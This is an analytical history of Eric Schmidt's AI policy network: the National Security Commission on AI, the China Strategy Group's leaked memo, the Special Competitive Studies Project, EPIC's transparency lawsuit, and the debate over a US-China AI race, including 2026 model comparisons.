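# Eric Schmidt's policy network: the AI commission, the China Strategy Group and the Special Competitive Studies Project

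## Schmidt's entry into defence policy and the AI commission, 2016 to 2021

Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, led three bodies between 2018 and 2021 that advised the United States on artificial intelligence (AI) and on technological rivalry with China. Congress created the first, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the commission), in 2018, and it closed on 1 October 2021. Schmidt convened the second, the China Strategy Group, in July 2020 with Jared Cohen, his co-author on *The New Digital Age*. It was an informal circle of 15 people. On 5 October 2021 Schmidt launched the third, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that still operates.

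The China Strategy Group formed eight months before the AI commission published its final report, and the group's memo leaked in January 2021, two months before the report. Because their work overlapped, whether the group was a side project or a step from the commission to the Special Competitive Studies Project depends on the people, money and proposals that the three had in common.

### The Defense Innovation Board

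After a cyberattack on Google in 2009, Schmidt argued that the company should stay in China and help the country become more open, but he lost the argument within the company. *The Bridge Builder*, a profile in the magazine The Wire China (Northrop, 2022), dates his shift to treating China as a rival to 2018 to 2021, when he chaired the commission.

Schmidt entered defence policy through Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, whom he met in 2015 at a Washington seminar on government use of technology. Schmidt had already sat on President Obama's council of science advisers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Carter later asked him to chair a new Defense Innovation Board, which would give the Pentagon independent advice on modernising the armed forces and adopting new technology. Schmidt declined at first, saying that he lacked military expertise and was busy. Carter persisted, and in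 2016 Schmidt became the board's first chairman. Its members included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

As chairman, Schmidt toured more than 100 military bases. At an air base in Qatar he found staff planning refuelling flights on whiteboards, and he recommended software instead. The role also took him to the Pentagon, where he first met Yll Bajraktari, who was on the staff of Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence. Work later became vice chair of the AI commission, and Bajraktari ran its staff and then SCSP. Bajraktari told Northrop that Schmidt saw a widening gap between the technology inside government and outside it.

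The first complaint about Schmidt's dual role also arose from his work on the board. Roma Laster, the official who policed conflicts of interest there, objected after Schmidt asked a briefer which cloud provider a project used and, on hearing it was Amazon, asked whether the team had considered another. Laster worried that he was hinting at Google. ProPublica reported the episode, and Schmidt declined to comment. Northrop found no evidence that Google received preferential treatment in contracts because of Schmidt.

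### The commission's mandate and members

Congress created the commission in Section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 to recommend ways of advancing AI and related technologies to meet the country's national security and defence needs. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, the law directed the commissioners to look at national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, research investment, the workforce, and the risks and ethics of military use. The law also let the commission consider "any other matters" it thought relevant to the common defence, according to a copy among the internal papers that EPIC (2020), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, obtained from the commission. This mandate gave the commissioners ample room to turn a study of AI into a study of competition with China.

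The Pentagon filled two of the commission's 15 seats, the Commerce Department filled one, and six congressional committees filled two each, according to NSCAI's official list. Leaders of both parties on those committees made the choices, so the commission could fairly call itself bipartisan. Senator Mark Warner first picked a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Warner then chose Chris Darby, the head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, Inside Defense reported.

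Six of the members matter most for what followed:

| Commissioner | Position | Nominator |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, chair | Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture | Rep. Mac Thornberry (Republican), House Armed Services Committee |
| Robert Work, vice chair | Former deputy secretary of defence | Sen. Jack Reed (Democrat), Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Andy Jassy | Head of Amazon Web Services, later chief executive of Amazon | Rep. Greg Walden (Republican), House Energy and Commerce Committee |
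| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (Republican), House Intelligence Committee |
| Gilman Louie | Venture investor, former chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Wilbur Ross, Secretary of Commerce |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University, former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Sen. Richard Burr (Republican), Senate Intelligence Committee |

Matheny also joined the China Strategy Group. When Schmidt became chair of the AI commission, he was still leading the Defense Innovation Board and advising Google's parent company, Alphabet, on technology, according to Inside Defense's *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*.

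Bajraktari, as executive director, ran a staff that was large for a temporary body. Excluding interns and outside contributors, NSCAI's *Staff List* has 44 names, 29 of them in research and analysis. In his *Letter from the Executive Director* in the final report, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. His staff took part in hundreds of discussions with companies, academics, officials and civil society groups, and received classified briefings that a private group could not have counted on.

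The commission answered to Congress and the President. It was a federal advisory committee, which must open many of its meetings and records to the public. By its own account in the NSCAI preface, it held five public plenary sessions totalling about 15 hours and released more than 2,500 pages in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. EPIC, which had to sue for records, considered the commission much less open than that account suggests.

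The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and issued advice throughout their term. They delivered an initial report that July and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and also produced papers on COVID-19 and quarterly memorandums. They drafted legislation and executive orders to accompany their proposals, so that a congressional office that liked a proposal could start from a finished text.

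### The final report of March 2021

The commission's final report, about 750 pages long, mentions China more than 600 times, according to Northrop, although Congress had not named China in the mandate. Paul Lekas, a former commission staff member, told her that the whole report was in some ways framed around the challenge from China and that the commission had turned the discussion of AI toward geopolitics.

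NSCAI stated its central claim about China more strongly in some places than in others. In the executive summary of its *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change. They were more guarded in the chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, where they acknowledged that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but judged that the gap was closing quickly and that China stood "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it. Schmidt and Work went furthest in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, describing China as already a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. The commissioners were warning about what could happen without a change of policy, and did not forecast that China would win.

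Schmidt and Work wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, as Marine Corps Times (2021) reported. They wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $1 billion in 2021. They described the combined $40 billion a year as a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared this with the $10 billion that Eisenhower and Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

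The commissioners proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. They reasoned that technology policy was split among existing councils for security, economics and science, and that only the President or Vice President could settle disputes between them. The new council would write a national technology strategy and tie it to the budget.

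The commissioners thought the government's most serious shortage was talent. They wanted a Digital Service Academy to train future civil servants, a civilian reserve of technologists, and a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, for technologists already in government. They also wanted more fellowships in fields that AI depends on, and easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants.

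Schmidt and Work began their argument on chips by pointing out that a single plant, 110 miles of water away from China, produced most of the world's most advanced semiconductors. They estimated that reviving American production would cost perhaps $35 billion. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), given to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021, set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics. It called for domestic subsidies and for export controls on chip-making equipment that allies would also apply. It also proposed that allies join an American-led Emerging Technology Coalition to work on technical standards and democratic uses of AI.

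In NSCAI's strategy chapter, the commissioners proposed "targeted disentanglement" from China in key sectors rather than a complete break, warning that cutting commercial and academic ties could be costly for Americans. They also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology. In support, they cited an August 2020 essay by Schmidt, their chairman. Schmidt had convened the China Strategy Group in July 2020, so that summer he was working on the same question in the commission, in the private group and under his own name.

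### How much became law

The commission did not simply hand in its report. Bajraktari said that it would use its last six months to get specific proposals into the next annual defence act, according to Defense Daily. The counts of what it achieved vary a good deal, partly because they count different things:

- Over 19 recommendations entered the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. This is the commission's own figure, which ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* relayed in September 2021.
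- By June 2022, 54 pieces of legislation that the commission had written had become law, according to Northrop.
- A much higher figure, "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone, appears in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item summarising an article in Wired. It cannot be a count of separate statutes, since Congress passed fewer than a hundred that year. It may count provisions or recommendations.

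Northrop's figure of 54 is the most useful of these because it is the latest and covers more than one act. It most likely counts provisions too, since a single defence act can contain dozens of them. It does not distinguish them by importance, so a clause ordering a study counts as much as one creating a new programme. Even so, few temporary commissions have so much of their drafting enacted within about a year of reporting. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that most government reports are shelved but this one was not, partly because of who wrote it.

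### The dispute over the race

The framing drew criticism from people who otherwise took the subject seriously. Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, is on the commission's list of outside contributors. He told Northrop in 2022 that there was "an incentive to trump up" Chinese capabilities, and that he saw an enduring American lead. He also did not expect AI to greatly affect national security or the economy within ten years. If either prediction was right, the case for quickly spending tens of billions of dollars was weaker.

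Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, objected to the word "race". He argued that runners in a race are heading for the same place, so Americans could not condemn what China does with AI while claiming to be racing it. Bajraktari answered that the competition was ultimately about values. He pointed out that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use, and that the commission had repeatedly said the United States should compete by building AI on its own norms.

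Bajraktari's reply is a reasonable answer to Sherman, as far as it goes. Two countries can compete to build the same general-purpose technology while wanting different things from it. But the commissioners also wrote of a "race for AI supremacy", a phrase that conveys little about values. The reply also doesn't address Ding's objection, which was about the facts.

Better evidence on those facts is now available, and it favours neither side entirely. The research group Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The size of the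 gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of hard science questions, nearly all of which the best models now answer correctly, but 44% against 78% on a non-public software test.

The gap between Chinese and American models then appeared to shrink. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat its leading American rivals in a front-end coding ranking, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But British and American testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17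 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) was reporting that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

So Ding has been right about the lead so far, though several months is a small lead to call enduring. His other prediction looks much worse. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the ability to complete it already matters for national security. The commissioners were right that China would stay close, and the decade they warned about runs until 2031. Their warning is also hard to refute, because it applied only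 if trends did not change, and the US government has since restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly as they proposed. We can't tell from test scores how close Chinese developers would have come without those controls.

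## The China Strategy Group and its memo, July 2020 to January 2021

### Conveners and members

In July 2020, while the commission was preparing its final report, Schmidt and Jared Cohen invited technologists, investors, academics and policy analysts to write a separate strategy for competing with China. The 15 members of this China Strategy Group wrote in a private capacity, according to Axios' *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021).

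Northrop wrote that the group aimed its strategy at the Biden administration, though it formed four months before the election, when its members could not have known who would win. By the time they finished, they were openly criticizing President Trump's policies, which they thought had done little to stop the United States from losing its technological lead.

Condoleezza Rice hired Cohen for the State Department's Policy Planning Staff when he was 24, and Hillary Clinton kept him on, according to The Geneva Observer's *An ambitious US plan to confront China's tech dominance*. In 2010 he and a colleague invited Schmidt and a few Silicon Valley entrepreneurs to dinner at the department. Cohen then left government to run Google Ideas, the company's in-house think tank.

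Axios and Northrop between them named eight of the 15 members:

| Member | Position at the time | Role on the AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, co-convener | Co-founder of Schmidt Futures | Chair |
| Jared Cohen, co-convener | Chief executive of Jigsaw, a Google unit | None |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank | None |
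| Elizabeth Economy | China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Hoover Institution | None |
| Alexandr Wang | Founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI | None |
| Marissa Giustina | Quantum engineer at Google | None |
| Jason Matheny | Director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Commissioner |
| Gary Rieschel | Founding managing partner of Qiming Venture Partners, an investor in Chinese technology companies | None |

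Only Schmidt and Matheny sat on both bodies, so Schmidt seems to have recruited the group largely from outside the commission. The group had closer ties to Google than to the commission. Cohen and Giustina worked at Google, and Schmidt had run it. Axios described him as still a technical adviser to Google's parent, Alphabet, although Northrop dated the end of his affiliation to 2020. Rieschel had a different interest, since his firm had backed many prominent Chinese companies.

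### The case for partial separation

The group's memo, "Asymmetric Competition: A Strategy for China & Technology", began by conceding that the United States no longer dominated science and technology, and warned that China was "surging to overtake" it in critical areas. China still depended on the United States and its allies for some key technologies, the memo acknowledged, but it was investing heavily to make its own, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.

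The group called the competition asymmetric because it thought China benefited from practices the United States does not allow itself: corporate espionage, "illiberal surveillance" and a "blurry line" between the public and private sectors. A company that steals a design saves the cost of the research behind it. Camera surveillance gives a government a great deal of data and creates a large market for image recognition. Northrop reported that a presentation to the AI commission, which EPIC obtained through its lawsuit, had described mass surveillance as "a killer application for deep learning". The blurry line lets officials steer private companies towards national goals.

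The members did not expect China to give up any of these practices. They advised the government to plan for China to continue them, and to out-compete it without setting off a cycle of retaliation.

They then argued that "some degree of disentangling is both inevitable and preferable". They considered it inevitable because both countries were already moving that way, and because many of the American government's tools push the two technology sectors apart. An export control, for example, cuts off a Chinese customer, who then has a reason to find or build a supplier at home. They considered it preferable because they thought the alternative was a world in which China's undemocratic norms had "won".

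The argument for inevitability is partly circular. If American controls help drive the two sectors apart, then how far they separate depends partly on how much the American government uses those controls, and the memo was supposed to inform that choice. The other argument leaves out much of the middle ground. Plenty of technology trade carries almost no political norms, and democracies can regulate a Chinese product without banning it or adopting Chinese rules.

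The members did recognise some of this middle ground. In the passage that the South China Morning Post quoted, they said they wanted to avoid "unnecessary and counterproductive levels of separation". They also avoided the word "decoupling", which Trump's trade war had made common. About five weeks after the leak, the commission's final report recommended "targeted disentanglement", which is close to the memo's wording. The similarity suggests that Schmidt's two groups were thinking alike, but it doesn't show which had the idea first.

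Schmidt still held this view in April 2022, when he wrote the foreword to *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling*, a Carnegie Endowment report by the analyst Jon Bateman. He agreed with people in Washington who wanted some separation from China, but not enough to harm American interests. He added that the United States would have to keep reassessing how far to depend on its main rival. Few people would object to that principle, but it is harder to decide which ties to cut.

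### Choosing technologies and platforms

The group proposed tests for identifying "technological battlegrounds", the technologies most worth contesting. These included whether a technology was a choke point, which usually means that many products need it and few suppliers can provide it, and whether it posed a direct threat to American national security. The members gave gene editing and next-generation chips as examples. Advanced chips are an obvious choke point because few plants can make them. Gene editing seems to fit the security test better, since laboratories in many countries can do it.

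The group rated internet platforms on two scales, strategic importance and commercial value. Search engines, social networks, mobile app stores and messaging apps scored high on both. Video games and online shopping scored high on commercial value but low on strategic importance.

The members regarded banning a Chinese platform as a "last resort", because China's government might retaliate in ways that only hurt the United States. They suggested that the American government could instead accept dependence on the platform if the platform met certain requirements, negotiate concessions from China's government, or use technology to reduce the risk.

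In 2020 Trump was trying to ban TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, and to force its sale to an American company. TikTok rates high on both of the group's scales because it is a social network, so the government would have reason to act. A Chinese video game with the same revenue would rate low on strategic importance, and officials could probably leave it alone.

Officials would ban TikTok only if none of the alternatives reduced the risk enough. They might let the app operate if it stored American users' data in the United States and let inspectors examine its recommendation software. They might ask China's government for something in return, such as better access to the Chinese market for American platforms. Or they might require technical safeguards, such as encryption that prevented ByteDance from accessing users' data.

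These alternatives work better against some risks than others. Inspectors can check where a company stores its data, but they would find it much harder to tell whether someone has slightly adjusted what millions of people see, the other common worry about TikTok. The group's own argument that the line between the Chinese state and Chinese companies is blurry also makes it harder to rely on a company's promises.

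The categories are also fairly crude. A shopping app may rate low on strategic importance, but it can hold the home addresses and payment details of millions of people. Two of the highest-rated categories, search engines and mobile app stores, are among Google's main businesses. The ratings could still be right, since China's government also treats search and social media as strategic and blocks many foreign services. But at least three members had worked for Google, and the group was private and had no duty to disclose its members' interests.

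### Proposals for the United States

The members wanted a national centre for technology analysis and forecasting, an idea that was already circulating. In September 2020 Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at Matheny's Georgetown centre, co-wrote a report calling for a "National Science and Technology Analysis Center" (Axios, 2021). Matheny may have brought the idea to the group. Chhabra became the senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council, so such a centre had a supporter in the White House regardless of the memo.

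The group also proposed an Intelligence Reserve Corps of outside experts. The government would give them security clearances in advance so that it could call on them at short notice when a specific problem came up. The commission's civilian reserve of technologists was a similar idea, but the group's corps was specifically for intelligence work.

The members called for an organisational redesign across the executive branch to guide "a new era of technological statecraft". The commission's proposal for a White House technology council was one way to do this.

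The members worried that fewer foreign researchers were staying in the United States. They wanted to clear bottlenecks in the immigration system, invest more in science and technology education, and prepare researchers better for jobs in industry. They admitted that this conflicted with their aim of preventing espionage, because an open laboratory that takes risks and recruits from abroad is good for research but easier to spy on.

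For supply chains, the group recommended investment in domestic infrastructure and "ally-centric production", which would shift manufacturing towards friendly countries. This was cheaper than making everything at home, but it required allies to cooperate. The members thought the United States could not carry out its strategy alone, partly because it lacked the resources and partly because acting alone alienated other countries.

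### The T-12 and its critics

The group's main proposal for working with allies was the T-12, a forum of technologically advanced democracies, or "techno-democracies". Two members, Cohen and Fontaine (2020), had already proposed it in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, a Foreign Affairs essay published on 13 October. They argued that democracies were responding to China separately and often inconsistently. Their best example was the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The United States banned its equipment from American 5G networks and pressed other democracies to do the same, but many resisted because they had no cheap alternative.

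Cohen and Fontaine modelled the T-12 on the G-7. The G-7 began in 1973, when the American treasury secretary invited the finance ministers of France, West Germany and the United Kingdom to informal talks in the White House library. Japan, Italy and Canada joined later. The T-12 would also be informal, with no secretariat and no mutual defence agreement. Its members would start by sharing information on supply chains and agreeing standards for technologies such as facial recognition. They might also coordinate export controls and research spending. Cohen and Fontaine hoped the group would have about 20 members within five years.

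The essay's list had 12 countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. The memo's shortlist had 13 because the group added the Netherlands, which the essay had left for a later round. The group may have wanted the Netherlands because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Any agreement to restrict chip-making equipment would be weak without the Netherlands.

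Fontaine was promoting a similar idea through his own think tank. At an event that month, according to a CNAS (2020) transcript, he backed a proposal by CNAS researchers and their partners for a group of democracies to share information and harmonise policies. He acknowledged that supporters of the idea differed on the details.

The memo went further than the essay on institutions. Besides the T-12, the group proposed:

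- **An International Technology Finance Corporation.** Cohen and Fontaine had suggested a joint fund to lend money to developing countries that wanted trusted 5G equipment, and the corporation may have had a similar purpose.
- **Multilateral trust zones.** Countries in a zone could safely integrate their technology with one another. A zone might exclude countries that used Huawei's equipment, The Geneva Observer reported.
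- **A global standards agency.** This would be a permanent body with broad membership, along the lines of the OECD, and it could grow out of the T-12.

The T-12 attracted criticism even before the memo leaked. In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, written after the November election, former State Department official Steven Feldstein doubted that one group could both hold back Chinese technology and promote democratic norms. He thought holding back the technology called for security and intelligence partnerships, while promoting norms called for diplomacy. He also pointed out that a club of mostly rich countries would leave out Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where the competition with China was still undecided.

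Cohen and Fontaine had partly answered the second objection by naming Brazil and Kenya as possible later members. But countries that join later have less say in the first rules, and these countries most needed persuading. Feldstein's point about Europe was harder to answer. The European Union now makes much of its members' digital policy, and Cohen and Fontaine had left it out to keep things simple. France and Germany could not have promised the T-12 much on data or platform rules without the EU.

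A senior Western diplomat who had worked in Geneva told The Geneva Observer that the coalition might "totally lack legitimacy" unless it were informal. The group had proposed an informal T-12, so the doubt applies more to the standards agency. Governments outside the T-12 would have little reason to accept standards from a body that 13 countries had designed, even if others could join later. Existing UN bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union are slower, but China and most developing countries already belong to them.

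Other critics rejected the whole approach. In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, an essay from late 2021, Webster and Sherman argued that dividing the world into clubs of techno-democracies and techno-autocracies ignored how "stubbornly interconnected" people and their technologies are. Sherman, who also objected to the commission's talk of a race, wanted democracies to keep the ideal of a global internet. This is a fair warning about the drawbacks of blocs, but it does not solve the problem Cohen and Fontaine started from, which was that each democracy was deciding alone whether to buy from Huawei.

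### The leak and the competing strategies

Axios reported on the memo on 26 January 2021, six days after Biden took office. The memo was already circulating in his administration. The Geneva Observer, which also obtained a copy, speculated that the leak might have been a convenient way for Washington to test how allies would react, but offered no evidence.

The same outlet reported that Antony Blinken, the new secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, both supported the T-12. Blinken had used some of the same language at his confirmation hearing, a week before the leak. He could have done so without seeing the memo, because the essay had been in print for three months. Fontaine also had a connection to the new team through Kurt Campbell, who had co-founded CNAS and now ran Asia policy at the National Security Council.

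Other proposals for US strategy toward China also appeared that winter. In November 2020 the Trump State Department produced a China strategy of more than 70 pages, modelled on the 1946 "Long Telegram" in which the diplomat George Kennan laid the groundwork for containing the Soviet Union. The paper called for a "new strategic doctrine" to meet the challenge from China, Axios' *Scoop* (2020) reported. The Atlantic Council published *The Longer Telegram*, by an anonymous former senior official, in the same week that the memo leaked.

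These two papers differed on whether the United States could change China. The State Department's planners treated the Communist Party's authoritarianism as permanent and concentrated on containing its power. The anonymous official thought careful policy could reverse much of China's turn under Xi Jinping. Schmidt's group was closer to the State Department, because its members also assumed China would not change course. But they put much more weight on allies than the Trump administration had, which suited Biden's priorities better.

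On 16 November 2020, a working group of 29 experts organised by the University of California San Diego and the Asia Society published a more direct rival, *Meeting the China Challenge*, with recommendations on basic research, 5G, AI and biotechnology. The experts launched it at a press conference, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Science and Technology* page. Matheny also belonged to this group. In the second half of 2020 he was therefore advising on technology competition with China through at least three bodies, of which only the China Strategy Group kept its report private.

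It is hard to credit any later policy to the memo alone, because so many of the same people and ideas were in circulation. The memo supported technology alliances, better forecasting and selective separation, all of which were close to a consensus among Democratic foreign policy experts by early 2021. Its sorting of platforms and its Intelligence Reserve Corps were more distinctive.

Chinese scholars mostly took the memo as further evidence that China should rely on itself. Jing Vivian Zhan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told the South China Morning Post that China would need to respond by investing more, attracting talent from abroad and improving its universities. Wang Yong of Peking University said the previous four years had shown that the United States was "a very unreliable supplier" of advanced technology.

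Their reactions support the group's prediction that both countries would pull apart. They also show why it would be hard to do what the group hoped, which was to separate without provoking a response. Each American restriction strengthens the argument in China for building a domestic substitute, and a successful substitute weakens the restriction. "Competition Without Catastrophe", a paper from a Chinese think tank, was more conciliatory and called for dialogue and ways of managing disputes in cyberspace. According to The Geneva Observer, many in Washington read the paper as China's first response.

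### Members in the Biden administration

Two of the eight known members joined the administration. Economy became senior adviser for China at the Commerce Department, the post listed in UC San Diego's *Speakers & Moderators* (2021), a conference programme from that December. Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House, for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

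Both jobs were close to the memo's subject. The Commerce Department runs most American export controls on technology, and a redesign of the executive branch would have affected both of Matheny's offices. But Economy was already one of the country's best-known China scholars, and Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm, so the administration had good reason to hire them regardless of their work with Schmidt.

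## The founding of the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021 to 2022

While Economy and Matheny went into government, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) outside it. He announced it on 5 October 2021, four days after the AI commission closed. SCSP would recommend ways to keep the United States competitive in AI and other emerging technologies, with Schmidt as chair and Yll Bajraktari as chief executive. It already had its chief executive, four advisers and a staff when it was announced, so the planning must have begun while the commission was still at work.

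### The Rockefeller model and the first advisers

Schmidt modelled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger directed. They brought together prominent thinkers to study the main problems facing the United States during the Cold War and propose a national strategy, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021).

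Accounts of who had the idea differ slightly. Northrop wrote that Schmidt wanted to continue the commission's work outside government and took inspiration from the Rockefeller project. Bajraktari told senators in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that he and Schmidt founded SCSP at Kissinger's urging. Both accounts could be true. Schmidt and Kissinger co-wrote *The Age of AI*, published in 2021, so they had plenty of chances to discuss the idea.

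The Rockefeller study suited Schmidt as a model because a rich private citizen had sponsored it and it needed no mandate from Congress. Congress had set an end date for the AI commission, but SCSP could continue for as long as Schmidt paid for it.

SCSP started with four advisers:

- Robert Work had been vice chair of the commission.
- Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman, had appointed Schmidt to the commission.
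- Michèle Flournoy had been under secretary of defence for policy in the Obama administration.
- Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser in the Trump administration.

The four came from both parties but were a narrower group than the commissioners, who had included heads of large technology companies. Schmidt called them "my friends and colleagues" and appears to have chosen them himself, whereas members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries had chosen the commissioners.

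Schmidt chaired the advisers' first meeting on 26 October 2021, according to SCSP (2021). The staff presented draft research plans for six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms. They expected to publish their first findings late in 2022.

### Links to the commission and to the China Strategy Group

Northrop reported that roughly a dozen staff members moved from the commission to SCSP. That is about a quarter of the 44 names on the commission's staff list. By 2023 the commission's former chief of staff, Michael Gable, and its former director of operations, Angela Ponmakha, were senior executives at SCSP.

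Friends and critics of SCSP both described it as a continuation of the AI commission. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, reported that the team behind the commission's report would carry on with Schmidt's own money. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, called SCSP a "privatized version of the AI Commission". Bajraktari said SCSP was carrying forward the commission's mission and work.

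The China Strategy Group had much weaker links to SCSP. Of its eight known members, only Schmidt was among SCSP's founding leaders and advisers. Jared Cohen, who had convened the group with him, had no announced role. The names of the other seven members have not been made public, so one of them could have joined the staff. Flournoy linked the two organisations indirectly, because she had co-founded CNAS, the think tank that group member Richard Fontaine ran. But CNAS has supplied people to many Washington organisations, so this link is weak evidence of SCSP's origins.

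SCSP's accounts of its origin do not mention the China Strategy Group. In the launch announcement, Schmidt credited the Defense Innovation Board and the AI commission with convincing him that the country had to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". He left out the group, although its memo had leaked more than eight months earlier. Bajraktari did not mention the group to the senators either. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because Schmidt had little reason to publicize a private memo that had leaked. But SCSP took its chief executive, two of its four advisers and much of its early staff from people connected with the commission, and there is no comparable evidence for the group.

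SCSP's broad agenda is the best argument that the China Strategy Group influenced it, but Schmidt could also have taken that agenda from the AI commission. The commission's mandate was AI and related technologies, while SCSP's panels covered the economy, society and technology platforms. The group's memo had also gone well beyond AI, into supply chains and internet platforms. However, the commission's final report had dealt with chips, immigration and alliances.

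### EPIC's lawsuit against the commission

The move from a federal commission to a private organisation also changed what the public could find out. The commission had resisted disclosure for its first year, until EPIC took it to court.

EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission on 11 September. EPIC sued on 27 September, relying mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without waiting for a request.

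Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on FOIA first, on 3 December 2019. He held in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the commission was an agency and had to comply with FOIA. The law covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission in almost the same words. Congress had also exempted another new body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA in the same defence act. McFadden concluded that Congress knew how to write an exemption and had chosen not to exempt the AI commission.

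The government then argued that the commission could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency. McFadden rejected this argument on 1 June 2020 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). He explained that FOIA defines an agency more broadly than general administrative law does. The commission met FOIA's definition, but it was still an advisory body because it could not make binding decisions. Congress had also exempted the Solarium Commission from FACA, but again not the AI commission.

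The government also argued that the commission fell under FACA's exception for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden held that the commissioners were neither, because they had other jobs, served a temporary body, and met as a full commission only every other month. He dismissed EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act but found that EPIC was entitled to open meetings and records.

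The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after its first private one. All five public plenary sessions it later cited as evidence of its openness therefore came after the order.

The records arrived in monthly batches. EPIC said the first papers from the commission's working groups mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once. An outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and described wearable devices that measure how much employees talk face to face. EPIC also said Schmidt's emails showed his close relationship with members of Congress. These descriptions come from a group that campaigned for binding limits on AI, and an outside presentation does not show what the commissioners thought. EPIC acknowledged that the commission's final report called for risk assessments and an independent auditor of AI systems, but complained that the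 report proposed no firm limits for Congress to enact.

Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that EPIC and the government settled in July 2021 and that the court dismissed the case. The settlement covered EPIC's legal fees.

Schmidt convened the China Strategy Group in the same month that the commission held its first public meeting. The group let him discuss China policy with outside experts, and with a fellow commissioner, without public notice or published minutes. There is no evidence that he convened it to escape the court's order, and he may simply have wanted advice from people outside the commission.

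### Money and disclosure

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies to groups that Congress, the President or an agency "established or utilized" to get advice. Schmidt and Cohen established the China Strategy Group themselves. Its memo circulated in the Biden administration, but the Supreme Court has read "utilized" narrowly. In 1989 the Court held that FACA did not cover an American Bar Association committee that regularly vetted judicial candidates for the Justice Department. A group that sent officials one memo would be even less likely to be covered. SCSP is outside FACA for the same reason, unless an agency takes control of some part of its work.

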